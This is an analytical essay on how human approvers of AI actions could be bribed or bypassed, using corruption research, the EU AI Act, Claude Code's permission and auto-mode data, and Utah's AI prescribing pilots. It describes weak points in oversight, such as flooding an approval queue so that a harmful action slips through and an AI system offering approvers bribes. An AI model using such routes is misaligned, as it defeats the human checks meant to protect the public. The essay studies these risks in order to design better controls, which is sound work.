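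Suppose somebody offers a bank employee an $8,000 bribe. Her job pays $5,000 a year more than she could earn elsewhere, and she expects to stay four more years, so dismissal would cost her $20,000. If dismissal is the only risk, she gains by accepting unless the chance of detection is above 40%. If detection also means two years in prison and $80,000 in lost wages, her total loss is $100,000, and any chance of detection above 8% is enough to deter her.

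The bank could also raise her pay. Another $5,000 a year would double what she would lose by being dismissed to $40,000, so a 20% chance of detection would deter her even without prison. But giving that raise to all 27,000 employees would cost $135 million a year. It also wouldn't deter her if the chance of detection were only 1%, because her loss if caught would then have to be $800,000.

Becker and Stigler proposed a cheaper way to make dismissal costly. A new employee would deposit money, receive interest on it every year and get it back if she leaves with a clean record. A pension that she forfeits for misconduct works similarly. However, a support agent earning $5,000 a year can't deposit $20,000, and a dishonest employer could invent misconduct to keep the money.

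A bribe-taker may also lose less from dismissal than the bank expects. A year after the conduct at TD Bank, Low was working for another financial institution, where he accepted a bribe to falsify records for a new account. If the next employer doesn't learn about the bribe, the employee may lose only a few weeks' wages.

### Pay, audits and penalties

In the model, higher pay deters bribery only if there is some chance of detection. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky tested this in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (2003). In 1996 a new city government in Buenos Aires began comparing what its public hospitals paid for identical basic supplies. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months, then rose again but stayed 10% below their original level.

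During the first months, when buyers had most reason to expect an audit, better-paid buyers did not get lower prices. In the later phase, when auditing was less intense, 10% higher pay was associated with prices at least 2% lower, relative to the period before the crackdown. This fits the model, in which near-certain detection deters buyers whatever their pay, while a moderate chance of detection deters mainly those with a well-paid job to lose.

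The researchers observed prices, not bribes, so some of the fall may have come from lazy buyers starting to shop around. The government also didn't assign salaries at random, so hospitals that paid their buyers well may have been better run in other ways. But that wouldn't easily explain why pay mattered in only one phase of the crackdown.

Ghana tried higher pay on a much larger scale when it roughly doubled police salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?* (2015), by Jeremy Foltz and Kweku Opoku-Agyemang, used records from more than 2,100 long-distance truck trips to compare Ghana's police with its customs officers and with officials in neighbouring Burkina Faso, whose pay had not risen in the same way. After the raise, the police put more effort into collecting bribes, the bribes grew larger, and truckers paid the police more in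 total.

If officers faced almost no risk of dismissal, the model explains why the raise didn't reduce bribery, but not why bribery increased. Relatives may have expected more help from a better-paid officer, or superiors may have charged more for good postings, as superiors of irrigation engineers did in India. We can't tell from the truck records which explanation is right. The study is still strong evidence against raising pay without also increasing the chance of detection.

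The evidence for audits is stronger. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) reports an experiment with more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Some villages learned in advance that the government would audit their project, while the others had about a 4% chance of an audit. Engineers then dug into the finished roads to estimate what they had cost. Knowing that an audit was coming reduced missing spending from roughly 28% to 19%.

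Even when village officials knew that auditors were coming, a good deal of money still disappeared. An audit may miss the theft, or find it but lead to no punishment, so p in the model must be the chance that the employee actually suffers a loss. Villages that were certain to be audited also gave more project jobs to relatives of the people in charge, a favour that auditors were less likely to question.

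TD Bank could have learned a lot from a small audit. FinCEN found more than 500 inaccurate cash reports connected to Sze, and security cameras had filmed him at the counter. An auditor who compared a random 1% of cash reports with the video would have had a 99% chance of checking at least one of those 500. One wrong name might have been an honest mistake, but it would have given her a reason to check the same employee's other reports.

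There is less evidence on heavier penalties. Bank employees who take bribes already face up to 30 years in prison, which didn't deter the men in the table. Wilfredo Aquino's last transactions for Sze took place in February 2021, more than five years before he was sentenced, so colleagues had little reason at the time to think that bribery led to prison. Harsh punishment for mistakes could also make honest staff turn away customers who look slightly unusual, or close their accounts.

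### Giving each employee less to sell

A bank can also reduce b, the bribe an employee's help is worth. Ayala and Gerardo Aquino could each open an account and later remove a restriction from it. If the software chose a colleague at another branch who had to agree before anyone lifted a freeze, a criminal would also need to bribe someone he couldn't identify in advance. Many customers with blocked cards have done nothing wrong, so the colleague has to be available quickly. She also needs to see why the software blocked the card, or she will have no basis for refusing.

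Coinbase could limit how many records an agent opens, and show only the records of customers who have asked for help. An agent who could see 30 records a day would have much less to sell than one who could search them all. The software should raise alerts about staff as well as customers. Gerardo Aquino registered 86 accounts at one address, a pattern that a simple search could have found.

A complete ban on gifts from customers would have helped with Sze. Under a ban, accepting a $50 gift card is already a breach, so the bank doesn't have to establish what the card was for, and a teller who wants to refuse it can give the rule as the reason.

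Rewards for reporting a bribe make it riskier to offer one. If one employee in five would report an offer, a criminal who approaches five of them has a 67% chance of being reported. The rewards work only if somebody acts on the reports, unlike those from TD Bank's branches. Some employees might invent offers to collect the reward, so the bank should pay only when there is evidence, such as a saved message.

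## Who signs for AI actions today, and what existing sign-off jobs show

Banks have people check what software does, and other companies and governments now have people sign for AI systems that buy goods, prescribe medicines and write code. Some organisations require a person to approve every action in advance. Others require approval only for risky actions, or have someone review a sample of actions afterwards.

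The coffee chain could use any of these for its advertising agent. If the finance manager must approve every order, she can demand a bribe to approve one or to approve it quickly. If she approves only orders above $20,000, an advertising firm can avoid her review by splitting a $50,000 campaign into three invoices. If she reviews a sample of orders at the end of the month, she can't earn anything by delaying them, but a firm could still pay her to overlook an inflated price.

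### The power to override in European law

The European Union's AI Act has rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) points out that the law requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that a person be present. Under the official text (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it, but nobody has to approve each loan.

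This changes what an overseer can take bribes for. A loan the software has approved goes ahead if she does nothing, so an honest borrower has no need to pay her for a quick decision, though one who lied on his form might pay her not to intervene. If the software has turned an applicant down, she can ask for money to reverse the refusal, just as she could for an ordinary approval.

The law is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that pick a banned fan out of a football crowd. The stadium can't act on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it. A banned fan could therefore get in by bribing just one of them, but anyone who wanted an innocent person thrown out would have to bribe both. Police and border authorities don't need the second person where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

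None of these oversight rules apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027, as National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

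Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can check that a company has appointed and trained an overseer, but can't easily tell whether she would overrule a wrong answer from the AI. He cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance to relying on the AI too readily.

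### How often people refuse a dangerous command

Sending an approver something she ought to refuse is one way to test whether she would refuse it. Anthropic did this for Claude Code, its agent that writes and runs software. In manual mode, the agent asks the user for permission before it runs many commands.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% of the commands were harmful. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do seem to examine some requests. (A user may also reject a perfectly safe plan because she wants something different.)

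Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

The testers had none of their own files at stake, so people working on real projects might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to run the comparison, since it wanted to replace most prompts with an automated check that interrupts users less. That check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 commands that it allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 and missed 110.

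In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its subscription plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. By then, 62% of users had already at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command.

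An outsider has little reason to bribe someone who approves nearly everything out of habit. But if that person did take a bribe, they would be as hard to spot as a bank investigator who closes one alert that should have stayed open.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah first has a doctor approve every AI prescription, then loosens the review if the software performs well. The state's AI office can relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Its first medical pilots let AI systems renew existing prescriptions. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced that its software would issue first prescriptions, for mild acne. The software uses a face scan and a questionnaire to choose from a fixed list of topical treatments.

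For the first 100 patients, doctors must approve each prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them afterwards. After that, a doctor checks only a sample. Reports differ on how many doctors approve each early prescription and how often doctors sample the later ones. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes two doctors independently approving each early prescription and a monthly 10% sample in the last stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor and a weekly sample.

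To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, agreement from doctors on 95% of its prescriptions, and no serious adverse events among patients.

The other pilots follow a similar pattern. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Another company, Doctronic, could originally move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of common drugs could have qualified the company to renew a rarely used one.

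These targets make a lenient doctor valuable to the company. Suppose the company needs a doctor to agree with at least 95 of 100 prescriptions. If the doctor disagrees with 8% of prescriptions on average, the company has about an 18% chance of reaching the target. If the doctor disagrees with 4%, the chance is about 79%. The company could improve its odds by choosing the second doctor, without bribing anyone.

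Companies in the refill pilots employ the doctor whose name appears on the AI's prescriptions. At Nolla, the chief medical advisor is also one of the doctors overseeing the pilot. This gives the people checking the software a reason to want it to succeed, though it isn't evidence that any doctor has approved a prescription improperly. Utah's Medical Board had warned about financial motives in connection with the Doctronic pilot. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), the state replied that it had no interest in any company's finances. That reply may reassure people about officials, but it doesn't address doctors on a company's payroll.

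Utah has other safeguards. Doctors put their own licences at risk, companies must insure themselves or set money aside for malpractice claims, and the state audits the companies' monthly reports. The state could also choose and pay doctors itself to review a random share of the prescriptions, much as the Gujarat experiment did with pollution auditors.

### Who employs the approver

The state licenses the Utah doctors and the company they check pays their salaries, and both affect how they are likely to behave. Approvers of AI actions fall into four broad groups, which can overlap.

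Many approvers work for the firm that runs the AI system. The firm doesn't need to bribe them, because it already decides their pay and promotion. If an approver's team has promised customers a new product by Friday, she may find it hard to stop the AI agent on Thursday night. She is unlikely to extort money from her employer, who can replace her. But outsiders can bribe her to act against the firm, as criminals did with bank staff.

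A firm may instead hire an outside reviewer, who will want to be hired again. Suppose each refusal costs the firm $50,000, and one reviewer refuses ten requests a year while another refuses two. Switching to the second reviewer saves the firm $400,000 a year, so she could charge a much higher fee and still win the contract. Auditors paid by the firms they audit present the same problem. A reviewer can become lax without taking a bribe or thinking of herself as corrupt.

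If the law allows only licensed professionals, such as doctors or engineers, to sign, an approver has more to lose by signing carelessly, but her signature is also scarce. If few doctors are willing to sign for AI prescriptions, they can charge far more than their time is worth, and a company may have to pay them whether or not they read what they sign.

State officials don't depend on the applicant for their salary or their next contract. But an applicant usually can't go to another state office, so the familiar dangers are bribes, deliberate delay and extortion. In Utah, officials decide whether a pilot can move to its next stage. Their approval is valuable because a company that no longer needs a doctor to approve each prescription can serve many more patients at the same cost. Utah publishes the targets in each agreement, which makes it harder for an official to refuse a company that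 has met them or approve one that hasn't. But the state can end an agreement at any time and for any reason. This lets it act quickly to protect patients, but it also exposes companies to hold-up if an official abuses that power.

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from Germany's federal cybersecurity office, lists bribery among the threats to human oversight.

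### Nurses who pay for a signature

Some older sign-off jobs show what happens when the law requires a professional's consent. In many US states, nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, may diagnose patients and prescribe medicines only under an agreement with a doctor. Depending on the state, the doctor may have to review some of the nurse's records, or just be available by phone.

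Some doctors charge nurses for collaborative practice agreements. *The Economic Burden and Practice Restrictions Associated With Collaborative Practice Agreements* (Martin and Alexander, 2019) surveyed several thousand nurses with advanced training. Those working in rural areas or nurse-run clinics were more likely to pay a fee. Fees often exceeded $6,000 a year and reached as much as $50,000. The researchers work for an association of state nursing boards, which supports letting these nurses practise without such agreements.

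Part of the fee pays for the doctor's time and her risk of being sued. Suppose she spends two hours a month on the agreement and could earn $150 an hour elsewhere. Her time is worth $3,600 a year, so if we ignore the legal risk, a $6,000 annual fee includes $2,400 of rent. If she charges $50,000 for the same work, the rent is $46,400. The fee is generally legal and both sides can put it in a contract, so the rent isn't a bribe. But the nurse can't open her clinic without the signature, and in a rural county she may have only one or two doctors to ask.

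A rule that requires a doctor's name on every AI prescription could create the same kind of income. That income should stay small if the company can choose any doctor in the state, and grow if the law limits how many AI systems one doctor can supervise. The limit may still be worthwhile, since a doctor who supervises fifty systems probably can't review any of them properly.

### Done Global's prescribers

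Done Global, an American company, sold online treatment for attention-deficit disorder by subscription. US prosecutors said it arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills of Adderall and other stimulants and took in more than $100 million. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute controlled drugs illegally.

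Patients couldn't get the pills without a prescriber's consent, and the company's income depended on that consent. According to prosecutors, the company kept first appointments under 30 minutes and told prescribers to provide stimulants even to patients who didn't qualify. After the first consultation, it paid prescribers according to how many patients received prescriptions and paid nothing for follow-ups. A prescriber would lose money by spending an hour finding out that a patient should stop taking the drug.

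In this crime, the company put the incentive to say yes into the prescribers' ordinary pay, and no outsider bribed an approver. Utah has kept controlled substances out of all its prescribing pilots, which removes the drugs that people would pay the most to obtain improperly. It should also require companies to pay reviewing doctors the same for a refusal as for an approval. The Office of AI Policy says it writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by referring fewer cases to a person, but a doctor paid for each approval would still have a reason to approve too many.

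### Ten thousand documents a month

In many US states, a lender that wants to repossess a home has to go to court. Someone then signs an affidavit swearing that she has checked the records and that the borrower owes the money. After house prices collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month and didn't check most of what he was swearing to. Even if he did nothing else for 160 hours a month, he had less than a minute for each one.

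An employee who signed foreclosure documents swore to checks he hadn't made. Nobody had to bribe him, because his employer gave him far more documents than anyone could read. His statements about the checks were false, although many of the borrowers really had stopped paying. When the practice, known as robo-signing, came to light in 2010, several large lenders suspended foreclosures. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, which also covered other mistreatment of borrowers.

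At DocX, a Georgia company that prepared mortgage documents, employees signed other people's names, and notaries certified the signatures as genuine. The company produced more than a million such documents. Its former president, Lorraine Brown, pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years in prison in 2013. The forged documents looked much like ones that had been signed carelessly, so courts accepted both for years.

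Anyone judging an approval rule for AI can start by calculating how long the reviews would take. At five minutes each, 10,000 requests a month take about 833 hours, which is full-time work for five people. One person assigned to approve them all can't be reading most of what she signs, however honest she is.

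## Estimating the bribery risk in human approval of AI actions

An approver who has time to read every request may still find bribes worth taking, and a drafter can estimate when she would. The case below and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a trading company's AI systems start 500 actions a day, mostly orders and small contracts, and an outside approver must approve each one. Twenty approvers share the work equally, so each decides 25 a day. An action is worth $2,000 to the company and loses $200 in value for every working day it waits. An approver who gets caught taking a bribe loses $300,000 in pay, penalties and future work.

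### One bribe or a standing deal

The company could pay an approver to decide one action today instead of tomorrow, but the earlier decision is worth at most $200 to the company. If the chance of detection is 2%, the approver's expected loss from taking the bribe is $6,000, so the company would never offer enough.

It could instead pay her every month to decide all its actions promptly. This arrangement is worth up to $5,000 a day, or $1.25 million over 250 working days. If there is a 50% chance that somebody discovers the deal within a year, her expected loss is $150,000, and even certain discovery would cost her only $300,000. She gains by accepting, under the same condition as for bank employees.

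The difference comes partly from how detection works. If each of the 6,250 actions in a year carried a 2% risk of detection, she would have only a 60% chance of getting through the first day undetected. A 50% yearly risk implies a risk of about 1 in 9,000 per action. Such a low risk is plausible if the two sides agree once and disguise the money as a monthly consulting fee, because an investigator then has one arrangement to find rather than thousands of payments.

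The $1.25 million is an upper bound because it assumes that the bribe saves a full day on every action and that the approver receives the whole saving. If a day is eight hours, a deal that saves less than about an hour per action is worth less than her expected loss.

An approver who falls a day behind once can then decide 25 actions every day, like her colleagues, while delaying each one by a day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking both approvals per hour and the age of the queue. Her approvals per hour would look normal, so only the age of her queue would reveal the delay.

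Standing payments of this kind seem to have occurred in scientific publishing. Paper mills sell bogus research papers, so they need editors who will keep accepting them. George Washington University's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar* summarises an investigation that *Science* published in January 2024. A Cambridge researcher found Facebook posts in which a Chinese paper mill offered editors money. Further investigation found payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed up. Research Professional News reported that the investigation identified more than 30 editors who appeared to have acted improperly. The mills were buying undeserved acceptances, which are usually worth more than faster decisions.

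### Changing one feature at a time

The table shows the most that a deal for speed could be worth to one approver in a year. She gains from the deal if that figure is above her expected loss of $150,000.

| Change to the case | Yearly value of the deal ($) |
|---|---|
| None | 1,250,000 |
| Two approvers in series, with the same 20 people | 2,500,000 |
| Random assignment, one large company | 1,250,000 |
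| Random assignment, 100 companies with 5 actions a day each | 12,500 per company |
| Deemed approval after one day | 1,250,000 |
| Deemed approval after half an hour | 78,000 |
| Published express fee of $20 per action | 125,000 |

A single very valuable action can justify a bribe without a standing deal. If an action is worth $1 million and loses $100,000 of that value for each day of delay, saving one day justifies a bribe of up to $100,000. The approver stands to lose $300,000 if caught, so at a 2% risk of detection her expected loss is still $6,000. The risk would have to exceed a third to deter her from taking $100,000. If she can refuse the action outright, she could ask for much more than she stands to lose.

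Requiring two approvers in series makes extortion worse, as the model of several sellers predicts. If the same 20 people do the extra work, each decides on 50 actions a day and can delay all of them. The benefit is that, as with the dynamite factory, anyone who wants a harmful action approved has to bribe two people.

Random assignment does little against a large company that wants speed, because about 25 of its actions a day will reach the bribed approver anyway. It works better against a company that wants one harmful action approved, because that action has only a 5% chance of reaching her unless the company can withdraw the request and resubmit it. It also protects against bribes from small companies. An approver would need deals with at least a dozen of them to cover her expected loss, and any one of them might expose her.

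Staff can also interfere with random assignment. At Madagascar's main port, software was supposed to assign import declarations to customs inspectors at random. Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, looked for inspectors who handled the same broker's declarations more often than chance would explain. They found that 10% of declarations had been assigned in breach of the rules. Inspectors cleared these declarations faster and reported fraud in them less often. The researchers did not observe any bribes, but they think brokers paid IT staff or the port manager to get the inspector they wanted. In any half-year, the two most corrupt inspectors accounted for 55% of the lost tax.

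Deemed approval after a day doesn't change the figure in the table, because the original case already assumed that the approver delays each action by only a day. It does stop her from threatening a ten-day delay, which would wipe out an action's value. A half-hour deadline makes the deal unprofitable, but actions will go through unread whenever honest approvers fall behind. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, includes the option of doing the opposite when the queue is overloaded and refusing any action that nobody has decided on. That is safer for the public, but an approver's silence could then cost the company up to $2,000 per action instead of $200.

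An express fee limits the bribe, since a company that can openly buy prompt service for $20 has no reason to pay an approver more. The fee has to be low, because at $50 per action the deal would still be worth $312,500. A different approver also has to provide the express service, because the one seeking the bribe could stall that too.

Independent re-checks would not detect a bribe for faster approval if the reviewer looks only at whether each decision was right, because approving a harmless order quickly is a correct decision. Re-checks work much better against undeserved approvals. Suppose the approver passes one harmful action a day for $2,000 and a reviewer re-checks 2% of approvals at random. On average, the reviewer will reach a harmful one after about 50 days. By then the approver will have earned $100,000, a third of what she loses if the reviewer can prove the bribe.

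### When reviewing hours run short

The risk could grow because companies can add AI systems much faster than they can train people to review them. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that human capacity to verify what AI does will become the main limit on economic growth. They expect experienced reviewers' pay to rise faster than their efficiency, and companies to check only samples of AI's work because they can't check all of it. AI also takes over the junior work that gives people the experience to review. The best reviewers may end up in a few large firms that insure the results, which would leave applicants with few alternatives.

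The paper is theoretical and doesn't discuss bribery, but a standard queueing formula, which *SARC* applies to human approval of AI actions, shows how scarcity could make bribes worthwhile. If c approvers each decide μ actions a day, λ actions arrive, and P is the chance that an action has to wait at all, the average wait in days is

P / (cμ − λ).

Suppose each of the 20 approvers can decide 26 actions a day, or 520 in total. If 500 actions arrive at random times each day, the average wait is about 19 minutes. Skipping the queue saves the company about $8 per action, or $50,000 a year for one approver's share, so a bribe isn't worthwhile. If daily arrivals grow by less than 4%, to 519, the average wait eventually reaches a full day. Bribing one approver is then worth $1.25 million a year again, even though no approver is deliberately delaying actions.

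Mistakes can overload the approvers even if the company's business doesn't grow. If one in 20 approved actions goes wrong and comes back for another decision, 500 actions a day require about 526 decisions, and the queue grows without limit. *Queue & AI* (2026) argues that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing the AI's work and fixing its errors takes less human time than doing the work by hand.

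*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses "shadow price" for the cost of the delay that each extra review imposes on everything behind it. The best reply to the scarcity argument is that this cost gives the company a reason to hire more approvers. With 519 actions a day, a 21st approver would cut the average wait to about 13 minutes and save the company roughly $100,000 a day, so it would hire one at almost any wage. Scarcity therefore creates a lasting rent only if the company can't add approvers, either because the law restricts who may approve or because training takes years.

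Peer review offers some evidence that reviewing hours can lag behind demand. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites figures from a large submission system, where invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024 while the share that researchers accepted fell from 43% to 22%. If invitations only slightly more than doubled, the number accepted hardly changed. Major publishers have since reported submissions rising by 20% or more a year. But journals mostly rely on volunteers, and paid approvers would probably respond more to higher pay.

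In software development, people have responded to the shortage partly by skipping reviews. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports data from the vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, the median time to review a code change rose by 441.5%, and code changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. Both figures compare teams over time, so AI may not explain the whole increase. Developers who can skip a review don't need to bribe the reviewer, but the company also loses the protection that review provides.

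A system that relaxes its rules when the queue is long has a different weakness. In Wang and Rachev's model, the best policy sends fewer cases to people as the queue grows. An applicant who knew this could lengthen the queue with hundreds of harmless requests until the software approved a harmful one without human review. Limiting each applicant's share of the queue would make this harder.

How much an approver can extract also depends on how well others can monitor her. An "agency rent" is what someone earns because the person she works for can't fully observe her work. It tends to be larger for complicated tasks and smaller when many people compete for the job. Approvers of long contracts could therefore extract more than approvers of stationery orders, even with the same queue.

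### Reasons the risk may be lower

If the approvers are its own employees, the company can tell them to hurry, which removes most of the $1.25 million. Outsiders can still bribe them, as criminals bribed TD Bank's staff. A supplier that makes an extra $300 on each of three inflated orders a day could pay an employee up to $225,000 a year to approve them.

Logging every request makes stalling visible, because an auditor can see when each request arrived and who decided it. Catalini and colleagues expect tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later alteration, to make checking cheaper. But somebody has to analyse the logs, which don't record bribes. Madagascar's customs data included every change of inspector, yet simply ranking inspectors by tax collected per declaration would have been misleading. The most corrupt inspectors collected more than the others because they had arranged to get the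 most valuable declarations.

After Chalendard and colleagues reported their findings, an outside organisation began using its own software to assign the inspectors. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, but returned within months. Customs IT staff had found a way to keep 7.2% of declarations from reaching the outside software. The researchers discovered this by comparing the full list of declarations with the list the outside organisation received. An auditor of AI approvals should likewise compare everything the AI systems did with everything that reached an approver.

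Software can also check the approvers' decisions, and it gains nothing from a bribe. Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI system it checks. Suppose a company's AI systems propose ten harmful actions a day and a bribed approver passes them all. A checker that misses 10% of them lets one through, but a checker built on the same model as those systems might miss 60% and let six through. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru simulated governments and found that light safeguards reduced corruption in some settings but did not consistently prevent severe cases. A checker reliable enough to judge every decision could also make most of them. People would then keep the decisions that software judges badly, where a corrupt approval is hardest to spot.

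### Where permits are a poor guide

Most research on bribery at approval points concerns permits, licences and customs. Approvals of AI actions differ from these in who applies, how many requests there are, how easily anyone can check them and whether another approver can step in.

Unlike a restaurant owner who bribes an inspector, an AI system that offers a bribe can't go to prison, and its owner may not know what it has offered. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, found that people asked machines for more cheating when they didn't have to spell out what the machine should do. The tasks were not about bribery, but a manager could similarly tell an AI system to get approvals faster without asking how it does so. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "identity binding", which links an agent's actions to a person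 or company. This would give investigators somebody to hold responsible and make it harder for one company to pose as many small ones. Payments may also be easier to prevent than with a human applicant, since the company can block its software from sending money to any listed approver.

Frequent requests make a corrupt deal easier to enforce but also easier to detect. A restaurant owner who pays for one permit can't be sure that the official will keep his word. The trading company and its approver deal with each other 25 times a day, so either can punish a broken promise the next morning. But an auditor also gets 6,250 decisions a year from each approver, enough to notice within days if one of them is always late. A planning official who decides 25 cases a year produces only as much evidence in that year as one of these approvers does in a day.

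AI systems could also learn to ask less often. Overman and Bayati's (2025) *The Oversight Game* models an AI agent that chooses whether to act or ask, and a human overseer who chooses whether to trust it or check. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, any extra independence that benefits the agent can't make the overseer worse off. But this result covers only the overseer's interests, and if she takes bribes, those are no longer the interests of the people she is supposed to protect.

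Some AI actions are easier to check than a building or a driver. A reviewer can run a piece of code again, compare an order with market prices, or send the same request to two approvers without telling them. A ten-year contract is much harder to check because its faults may take years to appear. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes rollbacks, tools that undo an agent's actions. If 400 of the company's 500 daily actions were easy to undo, they could go ahead at once and a reviewer could look at them later, leaving only 100 that need approval in advance. But if the company kept just four approvers for those, each would still decide 25 a day and could still take up to $1.25 million a year in bribes for faster approval.

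Permit applicants often can't switch to another approver, because only one office can issue the permit. The same could happen with AI if the law reserved approval for a small group of licensed professionals. Otherwise, software could move any action that has waited half an hour to a different approver. An approver could then gain no more by stalling than under a half-hour deemed approval, and no action would go through unread. This works only if the other approvers have time to spare. In the invented case, if one approver stalled, the other 19 could decide only 494 of the 500 actions that arrive each day, so the company would need at least one extra approver.
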